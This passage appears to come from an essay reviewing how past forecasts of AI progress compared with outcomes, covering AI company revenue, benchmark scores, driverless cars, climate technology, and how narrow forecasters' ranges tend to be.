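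Participants' largest proportional underestimate was for revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The outdated figure and the low growth forecast each account for about half of the error. One participant, writing in Planned Obsolescence, also greatly underestimated revenue and somewhat overestimated test scores.

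AI revenue has continued to beat forecasts. By Todd's account, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. AI also assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% forecasters expected. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now.

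Recent forecasts have been too low on test scores and sales, about right on the wider economy, and too high on machines that have to work unsupervised in public. Many of the forecasts in the last group came from people selling the machines, which may have biased them. But the tournament's participants, who had nothing to sell, were too optimistic about climate technology and too pessimistic about AI. Their superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million.

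Company leaders also make larger errors about some things than others. Todd finds that when the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen months. The executives who promised driverless cars were wrong by years. In 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company would have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of the year, then within weeks cut the target to about 60, double the existing fleet.

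The period also matters, because forecasts of test scores have been too early when progress was about to fall short of expectations and too late when it was about to speed up. Simon's forecast about chess, which has clear rules much like a modern benchmark, was thirty years too early. Researchers' forecasts in 2016 were about right on average, and those in 2022 and 2024 were too late. Forecasts about robots and cars have mostly been too early, but Waymo arrived in San Francisco before the date Brooks predicted, so a cautious forecast can fail there too.

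Forecasters would gain more from giving wider ranges than from knowing which way forecasts usually err. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. When asked how AI would rank in a major programming contest by 2027, optimists and sceptics both gave such narrow ranges that at least half of the ranges will be wrong, whatever the result.
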